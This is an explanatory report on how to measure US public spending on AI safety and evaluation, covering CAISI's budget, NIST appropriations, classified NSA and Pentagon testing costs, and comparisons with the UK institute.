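# Measuring public spending on AI safety and evaluation when budgets are classified or opaque

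## What counts as public spending on AI safety and evaluation?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The National Security Agency (NSA) is a Pentagon intelligence agency with a classified budget. A September 2026 press report citing two unnamed sources put its spending on model testing that year in the billions of dollars.

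If "billions" means at least two billion dollars, CAISI's $10 million is at most 0.5% of the NSA's spending, and published budgets would leave out nearly all of the American effort. But the two figures may not measure the same thing. CAISI's figure is what Congress allowed one office to spend, while the NSA's comes from anonymous sources describing what the agency was paying for what they called testing. A fair comparison depends on which activities count, which stage of the budget process each figure comes from, and why some of the spending is not public.

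CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began as the US AI Safety Institute. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". By November the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to an Associated Press report in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. The fiscal 2026 budget papers use the older name.

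### Safety, evaluation and oversight

AI safety spending is public money spent on finding, understanding or reducing harm from AI systems, rather than on building or using them. Research is the clearest case. A letter to House appropriators published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) lists interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, among the fields of NIST's AI work. An interpretability researcher's salary counts as spending on safety research if the purpose of the work is to catch or prevent harmful behaviour.

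Evaluation means testing an AI model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. An executive order of June 2026 requires national security agencies to develop classified methods for determining when a model is good enough at hacking to warrant closer government scrutiny. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Money spent on staff and computing time for such a test counts as evaluation spending.

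Much spending on evaluation is also spending on safety, but an agency may test a model only to decide whether to buy it. The NSA seems to have both purposes. Its deputy director wants "access to all the models" on the market, and ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* links this to both the June order on testing and the agency's push to acquire and field AI faster. So the NSA could have a very large testing budget and spend only a modest part of it on testing for harm.

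Oversight is the work of regulators, auditors and inspectors who supervise AI developers or government users of AI. The June order does not create oversight of developers, since participation is voluntary and the order rules out licensing. Under the American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026, developers would have to give covered models to the NSA before release and could generally deploy them only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The test might be the same one that developers now volunteer for, but the bill would add the cost of writing the rules and checking that companies follow them, and that cost is oversight spending.

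The Associated Press report compares AI with cars, where a single American regulator crashes vehicles with dummies inside, analyses the data and sets national standards. Because one budget can cover all three activities, the agency's total would reveal little about how much it spent on testing.

### Where the edges are in dispute

Cybersecurity causes the most confusion, because "AI and cybersecurity" covers several different jobs. Measuring how well a model can break into computers is evaluation. Guarding a model against theft or tampering can reasonably be counted as safety work, though it overlaps with ordinary protection of the machines the model runs on. Using a model to look for holes in a network is an application of AI and belongs in neither category. ExecutiveGov mentions testing the security of classified networks as one form that the NSA's access to models could take. The model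 would then be used to test the network, but a search of a budget for the word "testing" would count this work together with tests of the models themselves.

Weapons raise a different problem. Suppose an army tests a drone that uses AI to pick its targets, and the test flights show how often it mistakes an ambulance for a tank. The flights fit the definition of evaluation and may save lives, but they are also a normal step in building a weapon, and the army would pay for them even if it had no interest in AI safety. The Pentagon's accounts do not settle whether to count them, because research, development, test and evaluation share a single budget title, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains. A broad rule would count every trial, while a narrow rule would count only the trials that the army adds to find dangerous failures. The narrow rule is easier to defend,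 because the broad one would count routine weapons testing as spending on AI safety. But applying the narrow rule requires knowing why each trial took place.

Spending on compute, the chips and data centres that run AI models, is hard to classify because the same chip can run a safety test or translate intercepted messages. Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House has approved a classified request for $9 billion of advanced chips for the intelligence agencies. A shortage of such chips limits the ability of the CIA, the NSA and others to test or use the newest models on classified networks. Some agencies do set hardware aside for testing, but even then the models may be ones they want for their own work. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* reports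 that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has built a cluster of graphics processors to test and verify the models it is adopting.

How much of the $9 billion counts as evaluation spending depends on the attribution rule, which sets how much of a shared sum to include. A one percent share would be $90 million, nine times CAISI's annual funding of $10 million. If none of it counts, CAISI's funding again looks like a large part of the American total. A wide range of shares is defensible, and nobody outside the agencies has the records of machine time that would narrow it.

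### From announcement to payment

Even when people agree on which activities count, "spending" can refer to several different amounts. For example, a government might announce $100 million for AI safety over five years, and the responsible agency might have paid out $12 million by the end of the first year.

| Stage | What happens | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The government promises money over five years | $100 million |
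| Budget request | The government asks the legislature for the first year's money | $20 million |
| Appropriation | The legislature permits the agency to spend a stated sum | $16 million |
| Obligation | The agency signs contracts and hires staff, which binds it to pay | $15 million |
| Outlay | The agency pays | $12 million |

Every figure in the table is accurate, and a journalist could call any of them spending, yet the largest is more than eight times the smallest. Part of that gap comes from comparing a five-year total with a one-year figure, which is the easiest error to make and to correct. Dividing the announced amount by five gives $20 million a year. The other differences between the figures are harder to see, and American practice has examples of each.

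A request may be a poor guide to what a legislature does. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million. Congress appropriated $1.85 billion, more than twice as much, according to the letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published. Legislatures can also take a long time to act on a request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), the Senate's bill to fund the Commerce Department for fiscal 2027, was still a committee draft on November 12, six weeks into that fiscal year.

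In the United States, authorizations can be mistaken for spending. Congress often passes one act to set up a programme and name a sum for it, and a separate act to provide the money. The Congressional Budget Office explains that when a law describes a sum as "authorized to be appropriated", the funding must still come from a later appropriation act. FedScoop reports that a House bill to establish CAISI in law would authorize $20 million a year. Passing that bill would not give CAISI any more money to spend until Congress appropriated it.

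An appropriation only permits spending. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the congressional statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 budget, which allots "up to" $10 million to CAISI. The figure that opened this section is therefore a maximum, and actual payments could be lower.

After Congress appropriates money, the White House budget office divides it up by quarter or by project before most agencies can commit it, and this takes time. *NIST Budget Update*, a slide deck dated March 27, 2026 (Gates and Szakal, 2026), shows that NIST's spending plan for fiscal 2026 was still under review in the executive branch almost halfway through the fiscal year, after the budget had become law.

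Obligations turn into outlays at different speeds. Salaries are paid within weeks, while payments on a big purchase can run over several years. According to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), Congress votes on the authority to commit money, not on outlays, and the payments follow when they fall due. For fiscal 2027, the White House expects 78 percent of all new authority to be paid out within the year. The invented programme is close to that average, with $12 million of its $16 million paid out, or 75 percent. But the government-wide average includes pensions and health benefits, which are paid almost at once. A programme of hardware contracts would probably pay out a far smaller share in its first year. For the intelligence agencies' chips, for example, the New York Times account warns of long delays before suppliers could build suitable classified facilities, even with immediate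 approval from Congress.

These delays can make the stages move in opposite directions. Suppose the legislature gives the invented programme nothing in its second year, but the agency still pays the $3 million it owes on the first year's contracts. If a critic said the government had cut AI safety funding to zero and a minister replied that money was still being paid out, both would be right. The appropriation is the better measure of what a legislature decided, and outlays are the better measure of how much has been paid. One country's announcement is not comparable to another country's outlay.

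### Two reasons a figure can be missing

Some figures are not published at any stage. One reason is that some programmes are mixed, meaning that they pay for safety or evaluation together with other things under one amount. A budget line is the smallest item with its own amount in a published budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* similarly defines a "program, project, and activity" as any item with a dollar amount in the appropriations acts or the reports that go with them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* explains that Congress typically grants money in lump sums that cover several purposes, and agencies then divide it among their programmes.

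NIST's $1.85 billion budget includes at least $55 million for AI research and measurement science, of which $10 million is for CAISI. There is no published split of the remaining $45 million or so between work on harm and other work, such as helping companies measure performance. NIST's spending on AI safety is therefore $10 million if all of CAISI's work counts and nothing else does, or $55 million if all the AI work counts. NIST is not hiding the split. Quite possibly no official has calculated it because none has ever needed it.

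Secrecy is the other cause. A classified budget is one whose amounts or purposes the government discloses only to cleared officials and legislators. Outsiders see only a top line, a single total for a budget whose parts are secret. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports that the United States published two intelligence totals for fiscal 2026, $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program and about $31 billion for the Military Intelligence Program. Neither total shows how much goes to testing AI models. Someone inside the government may know the exact amount, because an agency with a dedicated testing programme would have had to request money for it and account for it to the committees in charge.

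A secret programme can also mix safety testing with other work. If the NSA runs its tests with the same staff and machines as its daily work, even the agency's director might not know what share of the spending goes to testing.

These two problems need different remedies. Greater openness alone does not help with a mixed programme, because a government cannot release a figure that does not exist. Officials have to agree on a rule for attributing spending, and programme managers have to apply it to contracts and staff time. This is tedious and open to argument, but for a civilian body such as NIST it puts no secrets at risk. For a classified programme that already has a count, the government has to either publish some version of the figure or let a cleared person whom the public trusts check it. Outsiders can estimate the amount, but better methods will not give them access to the official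 figure.

When a classified budget mixes safety spending with other spending, the safety spending has to be counted separately before declassification can show how much there is. If the government declassified the whole chip request, readers would have official confirmation of the $9 billion but still not know how many of those chips were for testing.

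## How much do openly budgeted AI safety bodies receive?

CAISI has the clearest budget figure of any American AI safety body, but even its total depends on how a loan is counted. Congress allowed the office up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding for the year at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from another part of the government.

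The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India have their own institutes, and the European Union has its AI Office. Each draws on a different budget, with its own currency and usually its own fiscal year. Comparing them with CAISI requires matching the kind of figure as well as the year, and the American case shows roughly how much difference this makes.

### What Congress gave CAISI

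According to FedScoop, CAISI's $10 million is the same amount it received in each of the two previous fiscal years, bringing the three-year total to $30 million.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million enacted for artificial intelligence in fiscal 2026. Its summary table of programmes has one row for AI and none for CAISI. If CAISI gets its full $10 million, it accounts for about 18 percent of the AI row. The row pays for the equivalent of 82 full-time staff, or roughly $680,000 each. That is far more than a federal scientist earns, so much of the money must go to non-salary items such as contracts, equipment and overheads.

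The AI row belongs to a larger programme that also covers quantum science and biotechnology, and NIST's yearly commitments are easier to see at that level. Congress appropriated $154.1 million for the programme in fiscal 2025, and NIST committed $138.6 million. For fiscal 2026, NIST expects to commit $223.3 million, more than the $203.4 million appropriated, using money the research account carried over from the year before. At the programme's fiscal 2025 rate, CAISI would have committed about $9 million of its $10 million that year, but a small office can easily differ from the programme around it.

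NIST's overall budget grew in fiscal 2026, but CAISI got none of the increase. Federal Budget IQ reports that NIST's main research account rose by $392 million over the previous year. NIST lists $405.3 million of that account as earmarks, which are projects that members of Congress chose themselves. Without them, the account shrank slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, so CAISI's flat funding was fairly typical of NIST's research that year.

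### Is a loan spending?

The federal Technology Modernization Fund advances money to agencies to improve their computer systems. Transformer reports that CAISI has a $10 million loan from the fund, split across two years, and so counts $5 million for this year on top of the appropriation.

$15 million is a reasonable measure of what CAISI can spend this year, since borrowed money can pay for a testing team's computers just as appropriated money can. But it may overstate what the government has decided to devote to AI safety over time, because CAISI might have to repay some or all of the loan out of later appropriations.

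Suppose the appropriation stays at $10 million, and CAISI spends the loan over two years and then repays $2 million a year for five years. It would have $15 million in each of the first two years and $8 million in each of the next five. The total over seven years would be $70 million, the same as without the loan. An analyst who counted both the loan and the repayments as spending would get $80 million instead. The true total depends on how much CAISI has to repay. If the fund asked for only half the money back, it would be $75 million.

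The loan is also hard to find in NIST's tables. In fiscal 2025 the research account received $4.3 million "for IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, the agency that runs the fund. This could be a first instalment of the loan, but the budget document does not mention the fund or CAISI, the amount is not $5 million, and the same row shows zero for fiscal 2026. The money could have been for something else, and the loan could have reached CAISI through a different account.

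The $10 million appropriation is the safer figure for comparing countries, with the loan reported beside it. Adding the two makes sense for estimating how much testing CAISI can do in a particular year, if the figures for later years show the repayments.

### Plans for more money

H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2032, a total of $120 million. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

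The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it. At a hearing the following month, he again estimated the need at closer to $100 million. Few on the committee seem to oppose a larger sum. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported an increase, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed the amendment, according to FedScoop.

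Accounts differ on why the figure stayed at $20 million. Obernolte told the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, attributes the outcome to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. Transformer also reports that the amendments were blocked before anyone formally introduced them, whereas Roll Call and FedScoop report that Obernolte offered one and withdrew it. He may have withdrawn it for both reasons.

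If the ceiling did determine the amount, $20 million is the most that House procedure allowed, and we can infer little from it about what adequate testing would cost. The $100 million figure is an estimate from Obernolte, not a costed plan. He withdrew an amendment on how many technical experts CAISI could hire because he did not know the right number. A serious estimate would need that number and the salaries needed to attract people from AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same July hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that private employers easily outbid the government for such experts.

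The bill has since stalled. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved by the Science Committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte said then that he might combine them with others into a single bill that could get a vote in December. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January.

Congress sets actual funding for fiscal 2027 separately, through appropriations. NIST requested $73 million for artificial intelligence, up from $56 million, with 34 new positions. The increase is $16.1 million after an allowance for inflation. AI is the only programme for which NIST proposed an increase. The request would cut the institute's total from $1.85 billion to $854 million, mostly by dropping the earmarks. NIST's summary does not divide the AI increase between CAISI and the rest of the institute.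 CAISI would stay at $10 million if it received none of the increase, and would have about $26 million, more than H.R. 9363 would authorize, if it received all of it.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its Commerce Department bill to the full House in May. According to a summary by the committee's Democrats, the bill provides $725 million for NIST's research account, excluding community projects, which is a cut of $119 million. NIST requested a similar amount, $729 million. In an account of that size, $73 million for AI would be a tenth of the total, up from under 7 percent in fiscal 2026, excluding earmarks. Giving CAISI more would then mean deeper cuts to other laboratories, which also have defenders in Congress.

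The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies as a way to "enhance American competitiveness". That aim covers much work unrelated to preventing harm.

None of these proposals has become law. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's analysis from late November, reports that the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none. A temporary law funds agencies largely at fiscal 2026 levels until December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that another extension was most likely. The administration has suggested March 31 as the new end date, while some Democrats prefer February.

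At an annual rate of $10 million, CAISI would have about $2 million from October 1 to December 11, and about $5 million if the extension ran to March 31. In that case, half the fiscal year would be over before it could expect an increase. Congress can write exceptions into a temporary law, and the White House has asked for several. Trapnell names requests for defence, the Golden Dome missile shield and fighting wildfires.

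The figures cited for CAISI and its parent are of several kinds. Only the first two rows below show money Congress has provided for CAISI itself.

| Amount | Period | Kind of figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Ceiling within an appropriation | Congressional statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ |
| $10 million a year | Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | Funding received | FedScoop |
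| About $15 million | 2026 | Appropriation plus half of a loan | Transformer |
| $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Proposed authorization | H.R. 9363, reported by Roll Call |
| About $100 million a year | Not fixed | Sponsor's estimate of need | Obernolte, quoted by FedScoop |
| $56 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation for all of NIST's AI work | NIST |
| $73 million | Fiscal 2027 | Request for all of NIST's AI work | NIST |

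### Does the British institute have six times as much?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The article gives no amount for AISI, but the ratio implies a little under $90 million a year if it is based on the article's $15 million figure for CAISI, or a little under $60 million if it is based on the $10 million appropriation.

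The choice of American figure changes the result a great deal:

| American figure | Ratio if AISI has $90 million | Ratio if AISI has $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, CAISI's appropriation | 9 | 6 |
| $15 million, with half the loan | 6 | 4 |
| $20 million, if Congress funded H.R. 9363 in full | 4.5 | 3 |
| $56 million, all of NIST's AI work | 1.6 | 1.1 |

If the original ratio is roughly right, AISI has at least four times as much money as CAISI has now. The last row is a reason for caution about that comparison. NIST's other AI researchers do some work that a British official might assign to AISI, such as developing ways to measure how models behave. Counting all of them would nearly close the gap, but it would overstate the American effort, since much of their work has other purposes. Leaving them out entirely probably understates it.

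Staff numbers are a partial check on the budget comparison. With almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, AISI would have less than twice as much money per employee. Higher salaries could explain some of this difference. So could grants to outside researchers or large purchases of computing time, neither of which requires many staff, if the British total includes them.

As an invented example of how much this could matter, suppose AISI spends $20 million of its $90 million on grants and $15 million on computing. That would leave $55 million for its own staff and running costs, which is five and a half times CAISI's $10 million rather than nine times. A like-for-like comparison would also subtract CAISI's computing costs. AISI's figure might also exclude computing altogether, if the institute uses publicly owned machines that another budget pays for, and $90 million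 would then understate the cost of its work.

The best figure to use is what AISI spent in a completed year, taken from the accounts of its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with grants and computing listed separately. Even then, Britain's financial year starts in April and America's in October, so a comparison for "2026" can cover periods that start six months apart, which matters if either budget is changing quickly.

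### Grants and the danger of counting twice

Governments also pay for safety research outside their own institutes. AISI gives grants to outside researchers, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have funded work on AI safety. A national total should include these programmes, but adding their announced funding to the institutes' budgets can count the same money twice.

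Suppose a safety institute has an annual budget of £80 million and puts £15 million of it into a grant programme. A public research council and a charity each add £5 million, and the government announces this as a £25 million programme. Adding the announced figure to the institute's budget gives £105 million, but that counts the institute's £15 million twice and includes the charity's £5 million, which isn't public money. Public funding is only £85 million, made up of the institute's £80 million and the research council's £5 million.

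Counting the money that recipients report creates further duplicates. A university would report its share of the £15 million as research income, so a survey of universities would count that share again. It's simpler to count each pound once, in the budget of the public body that first provided it, and to subtract transfers between public bodies.

The same mistake is easy to make with the American figures. CAISI's $10 million is part of NIST's $56 million for AI, so adding them to get $66 million would count the $10 million twice. An analyst who counts the whole Technology Modernization Fund as government technology spending, and CAISI's loan from it as AI safety spending, would also count that $10 million twice in the overall total.

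For an agency like the NSF, the harder question is which grants to include. Along with H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee approved a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource began as a pilot in 2024 and offers researchers computing power, data and tools. According to Roll Call, Obernolte said it would help them "develop safe and trustworthy AI". Some users may study how to prevent models from causing harm, while others may just want to build better models. Counting the entire cost as AI safety spending would probably overstate the total, but leaving it out would miss the computing used for some safety research. A record of what each project used the machines for would allow a reasonable division of the cost.

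The committee also approved a bill under which the NSF would support training for a workforce able to build trustworthy AI. This training might teach engineers to test their systems properly, or it might be an ordinary computing course that includes some ethics. The word "trustworthy" in a programme's title is weak evidence of how the money is spent, so an estimate of safety spending based on titles would probably be too high.

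### What the published figures miss

Adding up the budgets of safety institutes and grant programmes leaves out safety work done by public bodies with broader remits. At NIST, for example, the total misses any safety work funded from the AI budget outside CAISI. NIST also has a separate $88 million for cybersecurity and privacy, part of which may go to protecting AI models from attack.

Other bills that the Science Committee approved alongside H.R. 9363 would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, run a pilot on how developers document their models, and support research on identifying where digital content came from. NIST could assign these tasks to CAISI or to other teams, so a rise in CAISI's budget might reflect work that moved from one NIST office to another, with no increase in the national effort. H.R. 9363 also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of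 NIST. That move could also raise CAISI's budget without increasing the national effort if supporting staff and their costs moved with it.

These budgets probably omit computing costs too. If the Department of Energy's laboratories test a model on their own machines, the cost comes out of that department's budget, no matter who requested the test. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, possibly Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

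Companies also cover some of the costs of testing. CAISI has had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and when a developer gives the government early access to a model or has its engineers help with a test, it bears costs that don't appear in any public budget. Those costs are not public spending, so they don't belong in the total, but they mean $10 million can pay for more testing than it would if CAISI had to buy everything it used. A country whose companies cooperate less might need a larger budget to do the same work.

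The published total also excludes whatever the NSA and other intelligence agencies spend on testing models. If the press report is roughly right, that spending would exceed even Obernolte's $100 million.

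## Why do published budgets not show what goes to AI testing?

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon has requested $4.5 billion for "Collaborative Autonomy", the software and controls that would let large numbers of drones operate together. The money would pay both to develop the software and to test it on real systems, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The published request gives one amount for both, so readers cannot tell how much would go to testing. If testing took 1 percent, it would cost $45 million, more than four times CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026. At 12 percent, it would cost $540 million.

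The same part of the request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". Publicly, the money is meant to accelerate "disruptive capabilities", and the rest of the explanation is classified. Some details of the drone programme are also classified, though the Pentagon may never have calculated a figure for testing.

### How testing disappears into a programme

Officials usually build a budget around the things they plan to buy or develop, such as a missile or a payroll system. Testing is one of many activities that go into each of them.

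The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, studied AI in weapon systems in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The study gives the example of software that detects an adversary's submarines. To train this software, the military needs computers, engineers and many labelled images of different submarines. It must then check whether the software recognises submarines correctly.

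The test images usually come from the same collection as the training images. Suppose the programme pays $5 million for labelled images and holds back a fifth of them for testing. An accountant could record $1 million as testing, or the whole $5 million as data. Staff time is just as hard to divide. An engineer might train a model in the morning, test it in the afternoon and revise it the next day based on the results. If her timesheet has one code for the whole programme, none of her salary is recorded as testing.

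Testing also continues after a system enters service. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring, and notes that a problem found during monitoring can send the system back to an earlier phase. The Pentagon generally pays for development from its research account and for running a system from its operations account. The cost of testing one system can therefore fall under both accounts, mixed with other costs in each.

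No general rule requires programme managers to report how much of their money goes to testing AI. The amounts are not too small to report, since officials can separate small costs when asked to. The Pentagon's $350 billion request for mandatory funding, which is money outside the yearly appropriations bills, has a line of $4.55 million for equipment at the Defense Logistics Agency. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives the cost of producing the book, about $42,000, including $31,000 for labour.

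Some programmes do buy testing separately. According to GAO, the Army's Project Linchpin, which is setting up shared AI infrastructure, has a contract for test and evaluation services. An analyst could look for the prices of such contracts, but their total would miss every test that government staff ran themselves. An agency that hired a testing company would therefore appear to spend more on testing than one that did the same work in-house.

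### The Pentagon's first inventory of AI projects

To get a fuller picture, Congress told the Pentagon in December 2020 to catalogue its AI projects. The instruction came in a statement accompanying that year's spending law. The Pentagon's Joint AI Center compiled the catalogue by analysing budget justifications, the documents in which officials explain what they want money for.

GAO reported in February 2022 that the inventory had 685 projects as of April 2021, including 232 from the Army and 215 from the Navy. The research account funded 602 of the projects, and the procurement account, which pays for equipment, funded 83.

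The inventory left out classified projects and those funded from the operations account because, according to the Joint AI Center's documents, their budget justifications were not machine readable. Secrecy would have limited what the Pentagon could publish about the classified projects even if the inventory had counted them. Officials expected to find more projects in the operations account but could not estimate how many.

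Leaving out operations money is a serious gap in measuring testing, because the staff who notice when a model becomes less accurate after two years in service are probably paid from that account. The inventory was better suited to finding projects still in development, and nearly nine in ten of those it found were in the research account.

The budget documents did not show how much of a project's money went to its AI component, so GAO found that the Pentagon was "unable to identify the overall funding directed toward AI". Yet the same study reports that the Pentagon requested $874 million for fiscal 2022 to support its AI efforts directly. Both can be true if the $874 million covered programmes mainly about AI and left out the AI inside aircraft, ships and other systems. The cost of testing that AI would be even harder to find, because it is only part of the AI component's cost, which is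 itself unknown.

A companion GAO report, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2022), recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan to complete the inventory and its budget data, and the Pentagon agreed. After an executive order on AI in October 2023, the White House budget office asked the Pentagon for a plan to record its AI investments. The Pentagon responded with a roadmap that included milestones and completion dates, and GAO then marked the recommendation as implemented.

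The auditors had asked for a plan and received one, so the recommendation was met whether or not the Pentagon finished the count. The White House also rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, which may have reduced the pressure to finish.

### What the Pentagon reports now

The Pentagon has more recently counted different things. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports 378 AI "use cases" as of February 2026. A use case is a specific situation in which someone uses AI. One project could have several use cases, and a project still in the laboratory might have none, so the fall from 685 to 378 does not mean that the Pentagon is doing less with AI.

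For its April 2026 study, GAO chose Pentagon examples from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. Most executive agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon does not have to. Even a published inventory would not show spending unless it included costs.

The Pentagon also divides responsibility for testing among many offices. The Responsible AI Division in its chief AI office works on assessment, testing and monitoring. The division's task is to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust in it, and it also works on reducing policy and regulatory barriers. Its budget would therefore cover more than testing, even if the Pentagon published it. The military services and defence agencies have to find their own money and staff to carry out the Pentagon's responsible AI plan, according to GAO, so their share of the cost is somewhere in their own budgets.

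Official totals for AI are much larger than they were in 2022, but the Pentagon keeps changing what it includes in them. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy", according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Of this, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones and about $2.4 billion was for vessels that operate on or under the sea, which left about $1.6 billion for everything else.

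For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and a project to connect the military services' command systems. This time it listed autonomous vehicles and vessels separately, at $54.0 billion.

| Fiscal year | Official request | What the heading covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $874 million | Direct support for AI efforts | GAO |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | AI and autonomy, mostly drones | CDO Magazine |
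| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control | Department of War |

The last figure is 67 times the first, but AI spending may not have grown that much. The $58.5 billion includes $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure, which the Pentagon describes as an investment over several years. The $46.0 billion is also mandatory funding that depends on Congress passing a separate bill. Without that bill, the Pentagon's AI total would fall by almost four-fifths.

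The Department of War lists four parts of the $58.5 billion: the infrastructure, $6.8 billion to put AI into military and office systems, $2.3 billion for two command systems and $2.2 billion for research. These total $57.3 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion without a description.

None of the four parts is for testing. Later in the book, the Pentagon promises resources to evaluate its AI tools "in real time" and to test new autonomous systems, but gives no amount. The money could come from any of the four parts or from the remaining $1.2 billion. It could also come from a programme outside the AI total, since a team developing an aircraft would probably test the aircraft's AI with its own funds.

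### When the buyers do not know the cost

Separating out the cost of testing is harder when an agency lacks a reliable figure for the whole system. For its April 2026 study, GAO interviewed officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. Officials at all five said that AI costs were hard to understand. This suggests that many of the records needed to trace testing money through a budget would be poor, though the evidence is indirect because the officials were talking about prices and running costs.

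Officials on Project Linchpin said that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to keep it running. They also found it hard to predict how shared costs such as cloud computing would change. Suppose an agency counts $10 million in costs for a system, including $1 million for testing, and reports a testing share of 10 percent. If the system also uses $10 million of cloud computing from a central budget, the true share is 5 percent, or more if some of that computing was for tests.

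Licence fees can also hide testing costs, because a vendor normally sets its price to cover its expenses, including testing. The Army rejected proposals to charge around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet, for AI that helps aim the weapons of its new XM-30 combat vehicle. Had it accepted, the public would have paid for that testing without any government budget showing the amount.

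Agencies sometimes acquire AI without setting out to buy it. GSA acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that the agency had not asked for. An analyst who read GSA's original requirements would have found no mention of AI, and so no reason to look for the cost of testing it.

GSA also runs USAi, a service that gives federal agencies access to chatbots from several companies. It regularly runs a set of performance tests on leading models, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Tests like these, which help an agency decide what to buy, are evaluation but not necessarily safety work.

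Discounts also distort recorded spending on testing. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, is quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* as saying that federal agencies have relied heavily on trial periods and cheap introductory deals. As these deals end, agencies will pay full price, often based on how much text or other data the model processes. A test that was free during a trial might cost $50,000 one year later, so recorded spending would rise even if the agency ran exactly the same test.

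### Why two AI totals can differ so much

Outsiders face these problems with less information than the agencies have. Deltek, which sells market research to government contractors, searches the Pentagon's research and procurement requests each year for words connected with AI. Its *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) reports a total of $20.9 billion for fiscal 2025. The Pentagon's own total for AI in its requests of that period was about $1.8 billion, less than a tenth as much.

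Most of the difference probably comes from how spending is attributed to AI. Deltek counts the full value of any investment that uses AI even in part, because the published data do not separate AI from other technologies. If Deltek's list and the Pentagon's covered the same programmes, AI would have to make up about 9 percent of the spending on average for the two totals to agree.

The lists are unlikely to match exactly. A keyword search can pick up a programme that mentions AI only in passing, and the Pentagon may have left out some programmes in which AI is important but not the main purpose. The 9 percent is therefore a rough indication of how much the rule matters, and is too imprecise to convert one kind of total into the other.

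Counting whole programmes is useful to Deltek's customers. A company that sells AI wants to know which programmes might buy from it, and a large programme with a small AI component may be a good prospect. But quoting the $20.9 billion as the amount the Pentagon spends on AI is misleading, and Deltek warns that its totals are not the full AI budget of any part of the Pentagon.

This way of counting can also give the wrong direction of change. Deltek's total for fiscal 2025 was $2.4 billion, or about a tenth, below the level enacted for fiscal 2023, even though the number of AI-related investments had increased and many of the largest had grown. The total fell because a few big programmes shrank, including one for Army missile defence, and much of their money may have been unrelated to AI.

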